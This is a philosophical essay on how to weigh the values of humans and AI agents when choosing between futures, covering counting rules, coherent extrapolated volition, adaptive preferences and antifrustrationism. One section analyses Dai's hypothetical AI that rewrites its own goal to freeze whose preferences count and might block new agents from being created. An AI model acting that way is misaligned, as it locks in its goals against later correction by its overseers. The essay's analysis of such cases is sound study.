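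Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss proposals to measure pleasure by counting the smallest differences a person can notice, or by hormone levels or rates of neural firing. These proposals depend on hedonism, and an AI agent may have no hormones or neurons. Counting noticeable differences would also give more weight to agents that can notice finer differences, an ability an engineer could presumably increase.

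### Who is counted, and when

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the one-for-one rate is right. There are 8 billion humans and $n$ billion AI agents at the time of the choice, and each rates the futures as in the table. The totals, in billions, are

$$H: 8, \qquad S: 5.6 + 0.7n, \qquad A: n.$$

H comes first if $n$ is below about 3.4, S if it is between about 3.4 and 18.7, and A if it is higher.

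| AI agents existing (billions) | H | S | A | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.6 | 0 | H |
| 3 | 8 | 7.7 | 3 | H |
| 10 | 8 | 12.6 | 10 | S |
| 30 | 8 | 26.6 | 30 | A |

Only the date of the count differs between rows; the futures and the values of each human and each AI agent stay the same. An evaluator who decides before anyone has built such AI agents will choose H, and one who waits until there are 30 billion of them will choose A. Whoever sets the date can therefore settle the result, so counting "everyone who exists now" is not a neutral way to decide whose values matter.

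If each copy of an AI system counts, anyone who controls enough hardware can bring about the future they want by running more agents that want it too. The owner of a large data centre might start thousands of copies in a day, while humans need about two decades to raise another adult. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom warn that mass-produced digital minds could together have far stronger claims to resources and influence than humans have. They think ignoring those claims could be a moral catastrophe, but honouring them naively could be a disaster for humanity.

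An evaluator might respond by counting identical copies as one agent. But copies stop being identical as soon as they have different experiences, and a rule that ignores small differences needs a threshold for what counts as small. The evaluator could instead count each set of values once, however many agents hold it. In the example, this gives S for any $n$, because it weights the two columns equally. But one person with unique values would then count for as much as 8 billion people who agree with one another, which is hard to reconcile with giving every agent equal weight.

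Differences in speed make the counting harder still. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that satisfying desires is good and asks whether it matters how long someone has held them. In his example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and somebody will paint a wall after they die. Alice wants it yellow throughout her life. Bob wants it blue for the first hour and green for the second. If each desire counted equally regardless of duration, the three colours would tie, and satisfying half of Bob's desires would be worth as much as satisfying all of Alice's. Bostrom concludes that the painter should choose yellow, and that a desire's weight grows in proportion to its duration, other things being equal.

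He measures duration in subjective time, the amount of experience an agent goes through. He argues from the example of an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer. Pausing an upload for a thousand years should not make its desires more important, and a slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses between steps. The desires of an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain therefore gain weight a thousand times faster.

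If the AI agents in the example had that advantage over the same stretch of calendar time, about 3.4 million of them would be enough to overturn H, and about 18.7 million would be enough for A. A newly created agent would start with almost no weight, because it would have held its desires for almost no time. But within about two weeks it would match a human who had wanted the same thing for forty years.

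### An AI that serves whoever exists

Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, shows what happens when the group keeps changing and a powerful AI has to serve it. He starts with an AI that maximises

$$U(w) = \text{the sum of the utilities of everyone who ever exists in world-history } w.$$

This AI could raise its score by replacing the present population with people who are easier to please. To remove that incentive, Dai considers a second rule, $U'$, which adds up only the utilities of people who exist at the time of each decision. The people a decision creates then add nothing to its value.

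But an AI that follows $U'$ has a reason to stop following it. Suppose it runs today, with 8 billion humans and no AI agents that count, and expects 30 billion AI agents to exist later. By today's sum, H is worth 8 and A is worth 0, which makes A the worst possible result. Yet the AI can foresee that the same rule will make it work towards A after the AI agents arrive. To prevent this, it rewrites itself now, while it still prefers H, to follow a third rule, $U''$, which adds up the utilities of those who existed at the moment of rewriting, $T_0$, and never updates the list. It might also try to prevent the AI agents from being created.

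The new rule is stable, since the AI has no reason to change it. But it gives permanent authority to whoever was alive at $T_0$. Dai doubts that many utilitarians would want the whole future to depend on the preferences of people who existed at some arbitrary moment. If the same AI had started after the 30 billion agents arrived, it would have made their preference for A permanent in the same way.

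Several commenters under *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* accept the result. wedrifid points out that many people alive now have altruistic preferences that could take future agents into account. jimmy wants an AI to serve him and sees giving others any weight beyond what he already cares about as a form of cooperation, so he would include the people the designers can easily trade with. MugaSofer doesn't endorse preference utilitarianism, but thinks that if human morality took that form, a list of human preferences from one date should work, because humans presumably wouldn't want to create minds with other values if they then had to give those values weight.

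These replies make the third rule more tolerable, but they change its justification. The original aim was to treat agents' values impartially. If later agents matter only because present people happen to care about them, or because the designers find it useful to trade with present people, then both the rule's justification and its results favour present people's values. Wedrifid and jimmy do not seem to mind this, but a pluralist who wanted to give every agent equal weight should object.

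Mitchell_Porter denies that a well-programmed AI would rewrite itself. He argues that a rule that changes with time and a rule frozen at $T_0$ are different functions, so they assign different values to the same future, and that the phrase "current utility function" doesn't distinguish them. He is right that the result depends on how the programmers write the goal. If they told the AI to care today about how well it will satisfy whoever exists at each later date, it would have no reason to freeze the list of people whose values count. But the preferences of people it might create would then affect its score, so it would again have an incentive to create people who are easy to please.

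The preferences of a fixed group can also change. LauraABJ, another commenter, describes a friend who was once addicted to heroin and did not care that he was wasting away as long as he could get more of the drug. An AI that served his preferences then would have supplied it. She thinks that locking an AI into the preferences of ordinary people today would leave no room for later growth.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

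Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, had proposed an answer to this kind of worry in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they hoped to be, and had developed further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed, rather than on people's present wishes. The addict's craving would matter much less than what he would want on reflection, and humanity could outgrow its present mistakes without anyone having to list them in advance.

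The extrapolation has to start from somebody's wishes, and Yudkowsky proposed humanity's. In the example, only the 8 billion humans would vote, however many AI agents there are. H wins if humans would still give the ratings in the table after reflection. But humans who understood the AI agents better might come to care about them and rate S above H. The AI would then aim for S, and the AI agents would benefit, but only because humans had decided that they should.

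Adding the AI agents to the starting group would answer that complaint but bring back the problem of copies. The problem would arise even in a group limited to humans if uploaded humans counted as human, since someone could upload themselves and make many copies before the extrapolation began. Reflection cannot easily settle who should be in the group, because the answer may depend on whose reflection the AI consults.

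Extrapolation also does not remove the need for weights when considered wishes conflict. The post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies Harsanyi's assumptions to the goals of an AI guided by extrapolated wishes. It argues that anyone who accepts them should give up extra terms, such as one for equality, because intuitions about how to distribute goods are a poor guide to distributing utility. That may be right, but the assumptions still permit any positive weights. Yudkowsky's emphasis on agreement avoids some of these conflicts but leaves the AI without guidance when considered wishes diverge. Humans who wanted only H and AI agents who wanted only A might agree on very little.

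### Factories, forest fires and sadists

Carlsmith finds the results hard to accept even if the evaluator has solved the problems of scale and timing.

He begins with a paperclip maximiser that has feelings and longs for more paperclips, and he is happy to make a few for it. He then imagines it without consciousness or emotion, as a mobile factory whose software turns raw material into paperclips. His sympathy mostly disappears, which troubles him because the factory might still have preferences. If satisfying preferences is what matters, it is unclear why they should count only when they come with feelings.

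Counting every agent's preferences also causes problems. People often attribute preferences to a system because doing so helps them predict its behavior. Carlsmith suggests that viruses, corporations, thermostats and forest fires might qualify under a loose enough version of that standard. An evaluator can exclude thermostats by requiring consciousness, or by requiring that an agent represent the world in some detail, but the two requirements might give different answers for an AI system. Billions of votes could depend on which requirement the evaluator chooses, and a theory based only on satisfying preferences doesn't settle that choice.

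Carlsmith's next case concerns agents whose values would clearly be counted. He imagines that he could save lives, prevent animal suffering and help to build a flourishing future on Earth, but that so many paperclip maximisers live in distant star systems that building paperclip factories here would satisfy more preferences in total. The maximisers will never visit Earth or learn what happened here. Carlsmith would refuse to build the factories. He also imagines a machine that keeps producing AI systems with randomly chosen goals, while a preference utilitarian in another part of the universe works to satisfy all those goals. That person would in effect be making the world random, and might reasonably wonder why they were not building a utopia instead.

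Whether such distant agents exist "now" may have no definite answer. Under special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Bostrom uses this against theories that count only a person's most recent desires, arguing that they would let someone with a fast enough spaceship escape their obligations. A rule that counts only existing agents faces the same difficulty, though the effect is far too small to matter over distances on Earth.

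Carlsmith's sadists pose a more serious problem. They live all over the universe, and each wants there to be suffering in one patch of desert that none of them will ever see. Even if the victim's wish not to suffer is a million times as strong as each sadist's wish, more than a million sadists will outvote it. Equal range makes matters worse because it limits every agent to a gap of 1 between best and worst. If these outcomes are the extremes for everyone involved, two sadists are enough to outvote one victim, no matter how terrible the pain.

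Carlsmith then replaces the sadists with paperclip maximisers who want the same patch of desert turned into paperclips, and the victim with a conservationist who wants it to remain sand. Although both cases can set many preferences against one strong preference, he feels that they differ, because suffering matters to him in a way that the sand doesn't. That means judging the worth of what agents want, which preference utilitarianism was supposed to make unnecessary.

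### Leaving out hostile preferences

Harsanyi had anticipated the problem of sadists, and in later work he argued that a utilitarian should leave antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, out of the sum. He reasoned that people's moral concern for one another rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. On his view, sadists remain members of the moral community, and their other preferences still count.

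This sounds more principled than banning sadists, and it can be turned into a test that doesn't mention any particular group. A preference is hostile if its aim is that another agent should suffer or fail to get what they want. Dorothy, whose only goal was to prevent the domino towers Chris wanted to build, is not hostile by this test, because she would object to the towers even if Chris had no interest in them, whereas the sadist would lose interest if the victim didn't mind. An evaluator could apply the test to both humans and AI agents, and its verdicts would not change if the two groups exchanged values.

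Some pluralists may also find a reason for the test in their own view, because someone who wants others' frustration for its own sake treats their values as a reason to act against them. But an agent's standing doesn't depend on what the evaluator thinks of the agent's wishes, and the sadist cares about the desert very much. Carlsmith asks who, if not the altruist, decided that sadists don't belong among the others an altruist is supposed to serve.

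Deciding which wishes to count also requires judgement. A tennis player wants her opponent to lose, and a victim of fraud wants the culprit punished. Someone who hates inequality may want the rich to have less even if nobody else gains. An evaluator who counts only some of these wishes will probably choose the ones that seem fair or understandable, and that judgement draws on the evaluator's own values.

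The test can also fail in the most important cases. Imagine agents who want as many brains as possible to contain a certain pattern of activity, which happens to be the pattern of agony. They bear the victims no ill will and would want the pattern just as much if it didn't hurt. Their preference passes the test, and with enough votes they would win. An evaluator who still rejects that outcome has to say that suffering is bad enough to override what these agents want. The distant paperclip maximisers also pass, because they only want the metal and bear no ill will towards anyone on Earth.

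## Judging each future by the values of its own inhabitants

An evaluator who counts only existing agents lets whoever exists on a particular date decide for everyone who comes later. The evaluator could instead judge each future by the values of its inhabitants. H would then be good to the extent that its humans get what they value, and A to the extent that its AI agents do.

Judging each future by its own inhabitants' values seems to be the most tolerant standard. It doesn't penalise a paperclip maximiser for its indifference to music, or human descendants for customs that would horrify their ancestors. Parents often judge their grown-up children this way. A mother who hates the sea can still think her son's life as a sailor has gone well, because he loves it. The standard also removes the difficulty about dates, since A has the same inhabitants with the same values whether the evaluator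 considers them today or in fifty years.

### Average and total satisfaction

The evaluator still has to turn the inhabitants' scores into one number for each future. Let $N(X)$ be the set of agents who live in outcome $X$, and $n(X)$ the number of them. Total and average satisfaction are then

$$T(X) = \sum_{i \in N(X)} p_i(X) \quad \text{and} \quad M(X) = \frac{T(X)}{n(X)}.$$

| Future | Inhabitants (billions) | Average satisfaction | Total satisfaction (billions) |
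|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| S | 55 | 0.7 | 38.5 |
| A | 100 | 1 | 100 |

An evaluator who averages the inhabitants' scores ranks H and A equally, with S last. One who adds the scores ranks A first and H last. Both consider the same inhabitants with the same values, so they disagree only about whether a larger population makes a future better. If H had 200 billion people, it would have the highest total. The inhabitants' scores don't determine which formula to use, so the evaluator needs a separate view about population size.

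Averaging ranks S last because S is the only one of the three futures in which agents with different values live together, and neither group gets exactly what it wants. H and A don't have this problem because nobody in them would disagree. This ranking is surprising for a standard chosen for its tolerance.

Each formula also gives strange results in other cases. If H contained only one contented human, its average would still be 1. If a trillion agents each scored their future at 0.2, the total would be 200 billion, twice that of A. Parfit called a result of this kind the repugnant conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living has a higher total. An evaluator who adds up scores also has a reason to fill the future with copies of easily satisfied agents, and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett has used utilitarian reasoning to defend large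 AI populations.

The total also depends on where zero lies. In the original table, 0 marks the least liked of three futures, which may not be the point at which an agent stops being content. With a fixed population, moving the zero would change every total equally and leave the ranking the same. Here the populations differ, so it changes A's total ten times as much as H's. If inhabitants are content only above 0.8, the totals are 2 for H, −5.5 for S and 20 for A, so S is worse than an empty world. If they are content only above 1.1, nobody is content in any of the three futures, the totals are −1, −22 and −10, and H comes first. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the inhabitants like their world, as well as how they rank it against others.

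### Futures that endorse or condemn themselves

Suppose that all the populations are the same size. There is still a problem, because the choice of a future also determines the values by which the evaluator judges it. In a self-endorsing future, the inhabitants prefer their own world to the alternatives. H and A are both of this kind:

| Scores by the values of those who live in | H | A |
|---|---|---|
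| H | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 |

A future is self-condemning if its inhabitants would rather have had a different one. For example, staying on Earth and leaving it would both lead to self-condemning futures if people who stay come to long for the stars and people who leave come to long for Earth. In the next table, a positive number means that people like a future, a negative number that they dislike it, and 0 that they are indifferent.

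| Scores by the values of those who live | On Earth | Among the stars |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth | −2 | 0 |
| Among the stars | 8 | 6 |

An evaluator might approve of a future if its inhabitants prefer it to the alternative. Both futures in the first table pass this test and both in the second fail it, so the test doesn't help the evaluator choose in either case.

The numbers in the second table come from a problem about marriage. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) describes someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. Philosophers have studied many such choices, in which the chooser's values depend on what they choose. L. A. Paul calls an experience that changes a person's values "personally transformative", and becoming a parent is a common example.

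The philosopher Phillip Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, distinguishes two tests for whether someone has chosen well. Let $U_X(Y)$ be the value of life $Y$ by the preferences the person would have in life $X$. The person who ends up with life $X$ has chosen well if, for every available life $Y$,

$$U_X(X) \geq U_X(Y) \quad \text{(first test)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad U_X(X) \geq U_Y(Y) \quad \text{(second test)}.$$

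The first test uses only the preferences the person ends up with. The second compares how satisfied each possible self would be with its own life.

Bricker rejects the first test by imagining a pill that would make a man the willing slave of a wicked master. The man's life would be miserable even by his own later preferences, but the pill would also make him prefer whatever actually happens to anything that could have happened instead. Taking the pill passes the first test because he will think every alternative even worse, but it fails the second because he would have been more satisfied with the life he gave up.

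Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, also defends comparing each life by the attitude of the person who leads it. In the tables, this means reading down the diagonal from top left to bottom right. H and A tie at 1, while the stars score 6 and Earth scores −2. In his view, how people would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for them.

Bykvist rejects the seemingly harmless rule that if a person would prefer one life to another whichever they led, the first is better for them. If the top row of the second table were 0 and −2, everyone would prefer Earth, including the people who left it, so the rule implies that Earth is better for them. But those who left would like their future, while those who stayed would be indifferent to theirs. Suppose a life is good for someone if and only if they like it while leading it. Then the stars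 are good for these people and Earth is not, so Earth can't be better for them.

The rule can also produce a circular ranking, even when nobody's own ranking is circular. Suppose that, from best to worst, people in future 1 rank three futures 3, 1, 2, people in future 2 rank them 1, 2, 3, and people in future 3 rank them 2, 3, 1. The inhabitants of 1 and 2 agree that 1 is better than 2, those of 2 and 3 agree that 2 is better than 3, and those of 3 and 1 agree that 3 is better than 1.

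Even so, a pluralist should hesitate to extend the diagonal rule from lives to whole futures. Bykvist is asking about welfare, which leaves out much of what people value. The space settlers may be happy and still believe that staying on Earth would have been better for its forests. An evaluator who considers only how each population rates its own future ignores this belief, even though everyone in both futures shares it.

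The diagonal rule also requires a common scale for people who will never exist together. H and A tie only because the table uses equal range. Bricker admits that his second test needs comparisons between possible selves, but thinks they are no more problematic than comparisons between one person's earlier and later selves. His example is a philosopher who can take a teaching job in rural Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. The philosopher hates the countryside now, but would come to prefer it to the city after moving, and would be far more satisfied there than as a taxi driver. Such a comparison is easy to believe for one person with one kind of brain, but much harder to make between humans and AI agents.

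### Giving present values some weight

The second test gives no special weight to the values a person has when choosing. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) argues for including them. He considers Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her present values, and police work would frustrate them. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

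Pettigrew's proposal is to average the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If $U_{s,i}$ gives the utilities of the person's self at time $i$ in a possible state of affairs $s$, and $w_s$ is the outcome in that state, its overall utility is

$$U(s) = \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(w_s), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{s,i} = 1.$$

The weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ determine how much say each self has. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, using their present beliefs about how likely each state is.

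Suppose Aneri now rates conservation at 10 and policing at 4, but would rate policing at 11 if she became a police officer. If her future self has weight $w$ and her present self has weight $1 - w$, conservation scores 10 and policing scores $4 + 7w$. Policing scores higher only if $w$ is above about 0.86. The diagonal rule would favor policing because 11 is more than 10.

An evaluator could treat futures in the same way, giving weight $w$ to the inhabitants' average score and the rest to existing agents. If all existing agents are human, H scores 1, S scores 0.7 and A scores $w$. H now beats A whenever existing humans have any weight. If only AI agents existed, A would win by the same calculation, so the result again depends on when the choice is made.

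The analogy with one person's life fails because the people who make the sacrifice aren't the ones who benefit. In a later summary of his view, Pettigrew describes himself as a collective of different selves that together make up one person, which helps to explain why each self should have a say. If Aneri sacrifices some of her present values to join the police, she will later enjoy the job herself, whereas the AI agents' satisfaction doesn't compensate humans for giving up H. The inhabitants of H and A don't together make up one person or one society, since only one of the two groups will ever exist. Bykvist's model excludes worlds in which the person doesn't exist, and human descendants don't exist in A.

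The analogy is even weaker when populations differ in size. Bricker has a good argument for averaging over a lifetime. A man with incurable cancer can die at 50 or live one more year in steep decline. Throughout his life he values the shorter life at 101 and the longer at 100. If his preferences are counted once for each year he lives, the longer life gets a total of 5,100 and the shorter 5,050, so adding favours a year he never wanted. Averaging correctly favours the shorter life. But an extra billion people are separate people who may each want to live, so the case for averaging within a life doesn't show that an evaluator should average across populations.

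Some present preferences fit the tolerant standard better than others. Bricker describes a diner who wants dessert later, but only if he still wants it then. If he is too full, giving him dessert satisfies neither his earlier preference nor his later one. Many hopes for the future are conditional in the same way, such as wanting our descendants to live by the sea if they will like it there. Ideals usually have no such condition. Someone who values honesty wants to be honest in the future even if they stop caring about it, and people who value human friendship may want it to survive even if nobody in A would miss it.

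### Adapted and designed preferences

One can give a future's inhabitants what they want by changing the world to suit them, or by changing them so that they want what the world already offers. The second may take far fewer resources.

The social theorist Jon Elster studied a familiar version of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. People who have never had a chance at an education may stop wanting one. If they say they are content, that is weak evidence that their society treats them well, because the lack of schools produced their contentment. Elster distinguished this unconscious process from deliberate attempts to change one's own character, such as learning to like a simpler life.

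Later approval can mislead in the same way. Pettigrew imagines Deborah, who has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who will face no such risk. She currently thinks it much better to wait. But if she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for any other. It would be a mistake for her to become pregnant now on the grounds that she will be glad she did. Pettigrew also reports a related worry from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge (a small change that steers their choices) afterwards only because it changed their values.

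AI developers may be able to go further and choose the preferences first. Suppose A contained 100 billion agents whose only wish was for seven to be a prime number. They would be perfectly satisfied whatever else happened, and A would still get an average of 1 and a total of 100 billion. The blogger niplav (2023) discusses a similar case in which parents select embryos or raise children so that their children strongly want to have been born. These people might be no happier than anyone else. niplav adds that if an engineer looked for the agent that most wanted to exist, the result might look more like a bacterium-sized web of diamond than a person.

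The forum post *Morally valuable post-human futures?* asks readers to imagine an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". The post suggests that few people would care which way it was set, and proposes valuing other minds by how closely their experience resembles that of humans. One commenter objects that a species without humour or love could dismiss human experience on the same grounds. This objection has some force against the proposal, but it doesn't show that setting the switch to "pleasure" has any value. Counting only conscious beings would exclude switches and thermostats, but not a conscious mind designed to have wishes that are very easy to satisfy.

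Excluding preferences because of their origin is also difficult. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, imagines a woman hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, it seems kind to give her the book once she wants it. An evaluator who ignored her wish because of its origin would leave her disappointed. A rule against implanted preferences might also exclude all the AI agents in A because their values came from training, while including humans, who didn't choose the genes and upbringing that shaped their values either.

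Designers may also wrong the minds they make, even if those minds are content. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain. A company creates her for its own purposes, foreseeing that the process will harm her. It erases any of her beliefs and goals that it doesn't want, which Bradley and Saad count as brainwashing. It might also design her to work happily for nothing. They still consider this exploitation, because Emma never freely agreed to her working conditions and the company shaped the attitudes it profits from.

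Someone might reply that nobody agrees to their first desires. Engineers who design a mind from the outset to love filing tax returns don't override any earlier values, whereas Emma's makers did. This weakens the charge of brainwashing, but it does less to answer the charge of exploitation, which concerns the company's control over the worker and how it uses that control. Whether the wrong is brainwashing or exploitation, someone who judges A only by its inhabitants' satisfaction will miss it. Emma's final score may be a perfect 1, and an evaluator who objects to how she got it has to appeal to something like autonomy or fair dealing, which Emma herself may no longer value.

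### Fehige's answer

The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Dietz quotes, summed up one response as being in favour of "making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". In the standard example, from Parfit, someone injects a woman with a drug whose only effect is to make her wake each morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy at once. She gains a satisfied desire every day, but it is hard to believe that the injection has done her any good.

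Some cases suggest, however, that forming new desires and satisfying them can benefit someone. Dietz mentions the benefit of introducing a friend to a hobby they will come to love. Death also seems bad for a newborn, who has no plans for later life, and a natural explanation is that the baby loses the chance to form desires and satisfy them.

Christoph Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) defends a strict version of Barry's neutrality, which Fehige calls antifrustrationism. It holds that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. Peter Singer has compared this view to a ledger in which a new preference is entered as a debt and satisfying it only cancels the debt. Antifrustrationism explains why it helps to give the hypnotised woman her book even though the hypnosis did her no good. It also removes any reason to fill the future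 with easily satisfied minds.

In the running example, counting only frustration makes a world with no inhabitants at least as good as H, A or S. Suppose that a score of 1 means an agent has no frustrated preferences, and that any shortfall from 1 measures frustration. Counting only the inhabitants, H and A each total 0, because nobody in them has a frustrated preference. S totals −16.5 billion, because each of its 55 billion agents falls short by 0.3. The empty world also totals 0, so it ties with H and A and beats S. If everyone in H scored 0.99 instead of 1, the empty world would beat H too. Dietz reports that Fehige accepts this pessimism, but most people think that a long and happy life with a few disappointments is better than nothing.

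Fehige's view looks less bleak if existing people's preferences count as well. Suppose that all 8 billion humans alive today want humanity to continue and rate an empty future at 0. The empty future then contains 8 billion units of frustration, one for each of them. If H's 10 billion inhabitants are satisfied to 0.9, H contains only 1 billion units and is clearly better. But total frustration grows with population. At the same level of satisfaction, a human future with 100 billion inhabitants would contain 10 billion units, and the empty future would again be better.

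Dietz explores a way to keep Barry's neutrality without the pessimism. A new desire would not count for the person deciding whether to create it, but it would count for everyone else, and for that person too once it exists. A bystander who knew about the hypnosis could then do the woman good by ordering the book in advance. But Dietz finds it odd that how well someone's life goes should depend on who is assessing it. The rule also leaves the evaluator with nothing to compare, because the preferences of everyone in H, S and A depend on the choice and so would not count.

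The draft book *Modal Ethics* (2017) argues that agents who create people must not leave them worse off than they could have been without greatly burdening others. This doesn't assume that creating them improves the world. Applied to preferences, the principle would forbid developers to build minds whose wishes the developers could easily grant but don't intend to. It would also give developers no reason to build more minds just because those minds would be content. That seems right for Emma and for the agents who care only about prime numbers. But the principle gives no basis for choosing between H and A, because the inhabitants of both have everything they want.

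## Counting the values of all possible agents

An evaluator who judges each future by its own inhabitants' values ignores what the humans of H would have thought of A and what the AI agents of A would have thought of H. She could instead judge every future by the values of all possible agents, including those that never exist. This group excludes nobody, and it stays the same no matter when she counts or which future she chooses.

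The economist Robin Hanson defended counting the values of all possible agents in the comments under Dai's post on an AI that serves whoever exists. Hanson thinks of ethics as a deal and asks whom it should cover. The options range from a dictator imposing whatever he wants at the moment to a deal that gives weight to every creature that has ever existed or could exist. Hanson warned that stopping short of including every possible creature may be a slippery slope. People who leave out possible creatures may go on to leave out future ones, then animals, then humans of low intelligence or with unfamiliar values, until only they and their friends count. He asked what principle could justify drawing the line at any particular point.

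Anyone who draws a line has to answer Hanson's question, but the question doesn't show that every line is indefensible. A pluralist gives agents standing because they care about things. Animals care about some things now, and future people will. An agent that never exists never cares about anything, even if we can describe what it would want. That looks like a relevant difference, and it gives no reason to exclude animals.

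One reply is that until someone chooses a future, the humans of H and the AI agents of A are all merely possible, so the evaluator can't exclude those who will never exist without first deciding who will. But this is only a reason to count everyone who lives in at least one of the available futures. If that means 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI agents, the totals in billions are 10 for H, 77 for S and 100 for A, and A wins because it has the most inhabitants. Adding a much larger human future to the options would add more humans to the count and could put H ahead of A, even if nobody chose the larger future. To keep the result from depending on which options are available, the evaluator has to also count agents who live in none of them.

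### Every ranking has a reverse

Dai ended his post by asking whether an AI that counts every logically possible utility function should weight them all equally. The commenter RobinZ answered that equal weights produce a null result, because every utility function has an opposite. Dai agreed and said he had meant the question rhetorically, to show that Hanson's proposal was incomplete.

The running example can be checked by hand because there are only six strict rankings of H, S and A. Suppose each possible agent gives 1 to its favourite future, 0.5 to its second and 0 to its last.

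| Ranking, best first | H | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, S, A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| H, A, S | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| S, H, A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| S, A, H | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, H, S | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| A, S, H | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each future comes first in two rankings, second in two and last in two, so the totals must be equal. If second place scored 0.7 instead of 0.5, each total would be 3.4.

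The general proof pairs every agent with its reverse. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If one possible agent has the utility function $u$, another has the reverse, $\bar{u}(X) = 1 - u(X)$. For any future $X$,

$$u(X) + \bar{u}(X) = 1.$$

Each pair adds 1 to the total for $X$, whatever $X$ is like. With $m$ pairs and equal weights, every future therefore has a total of $m$. In the original table, reversing the human scores for H, S and A gives 0, 0.3 and 1, and reversing the AI scores gives 1, 0.3 and 0. S has the highest total if only the human and AI scores are counted, but all three futures total 2 once the reversed scores are added.

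Changing the scale doesn't help. A utility function and its reverse have the same range and the same variance, so both earlier rules for normalising preferences treat them alike. Majority voting doesn't help either, because for every possible agent that prefers H to A there is one that prefers A to H.

Giving equal weight to the values of all possible agents is worse than having no guidance. An evaluator who finds two futures incomparable has no ranking of them, but equal weights rank all futures as equally good. A world in which everyone is in agony ties with one in which everyone flourishes, even if every existing person and every inhabitant of both worlds prefers the second, because agents who would prefer the first are also possible. Excluding hostile preferences wouldn't remove every preference for the first world, since an agent can want it without bearing anyone ill will.

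Another commenter, Nanani, doubted that people today could do more than guess at what potential people want. Counting all possible agents equally requires no guessing, because people can list every possible ranking by logic alone. But that list is the same whatever the futures contain, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

### Letting existing creatures break the tie

Hanson replied that the null result made the proposal "impotent" rather than wrong. He suggested breaking the tie by preferring to create the creatures that existing creatures want to exist, and then preferring to satisfy the new creatures' preferences.

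A tie-break sounds like a small concession to existing creatures, but it lets them decide everything. Suppose that every possible agent has a weight of 1 and each existing agent gets a tiny bonus, $\varepsilon$. The total for $X$ is then

$$V(X) = m + \varepsilon \sum_{i \text{ existing}} u_i(X).$$

Since $m$ is the same for every future, the ranking depends only on existing agents, even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a trillion. It therefore matters again when the agents are counted, and an AI following this rule could have the same reason to freeze its goals as the AI in Dai's post.

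Hanson's rule does differ from a plain count of existing agents, because it also counts new agents once they exist. If humans created AI agents because they wanted useful colleagues, those agents' preferences would count, including any that humans hadn't expected. This is more inclusive than a permanent list of those alive today, but people can still exclude possible successors whose values they dislike by not creating them.

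The rule also needs a reason for letting existing creatures break the tie when a coin toss would do. Hanson gave a possible reason elsewhere in the discussion, when Dai asked whether the deal required others to give anything in return. Hanson said that creatures get weight because they have something to offer, or because others with something to offer care about them. Merely possible creatures can't offer anything, so they get weight only if some actual creature cares about them. The commenter mattnewport thought that weights based on what parties can offer or threaten belonged more to realpolitik than to utilitarianism. Such weights also undo the equal treatment of possible agents that made the widest group attractive.

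### Simple values and values likely to evolve

The evaluator could instead give some possible values more weight than others from the start. If a set of values has weight $w$ and its reverse has weight $\bar{w}$, together they contribute

$$w\,u(X) + \bar{w}\,(1 - u(X)) = \bar{w} + (w - \bar{w})\,u(X).$$

Only the last term varies between futures, so weights affect the ranking only when a set of values and its reverse have different weights. Let $d_h$ be the weight of human values minus the weight of their reverse, let $d_a$ be the same difference for AI values, and suppose all other pairs cancel. Without the constant, H scores $d_h$, S scores $0.7(d_h + d_a)$ and A scores $d_a$. If both differences are positive, H ranks first when $d_h$ is more than about 2.3 times $d_a$, A ranks first when $d_a$ is more than about 2.3 times $d_h$, and S ranks first in between.

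One option is to give simple values more weight. A standard method in the theory of induction is to write each hypothesis as a computer program and halve its initial probability for every extra binary digit in the program. The same method would give some weight to every goal that a program can express, while keeping the total finite.

But a programmer can reverse any goal by adding a short instruction to do the opposite. A goal and its reverse therefore have weights within a fixed factor of each other, however complicated the goal is. Which weighs more may depend on the programming language. If the reverse of human values had the shorter program, $d_h$ would be negative and human approval would count against a future.

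This method also favours crude goals over complex ones. If a program for maximising paperclips had 1,000 digits and one for human values had 1,020, the paperclip goal would weigh about a million times as much. Preferring simple hypotheses makes sense when trying to find the truth, but a goal isn't normally a hypothesis, and it is hard to see why an agent should have less standing because its goal takes longer to describe.

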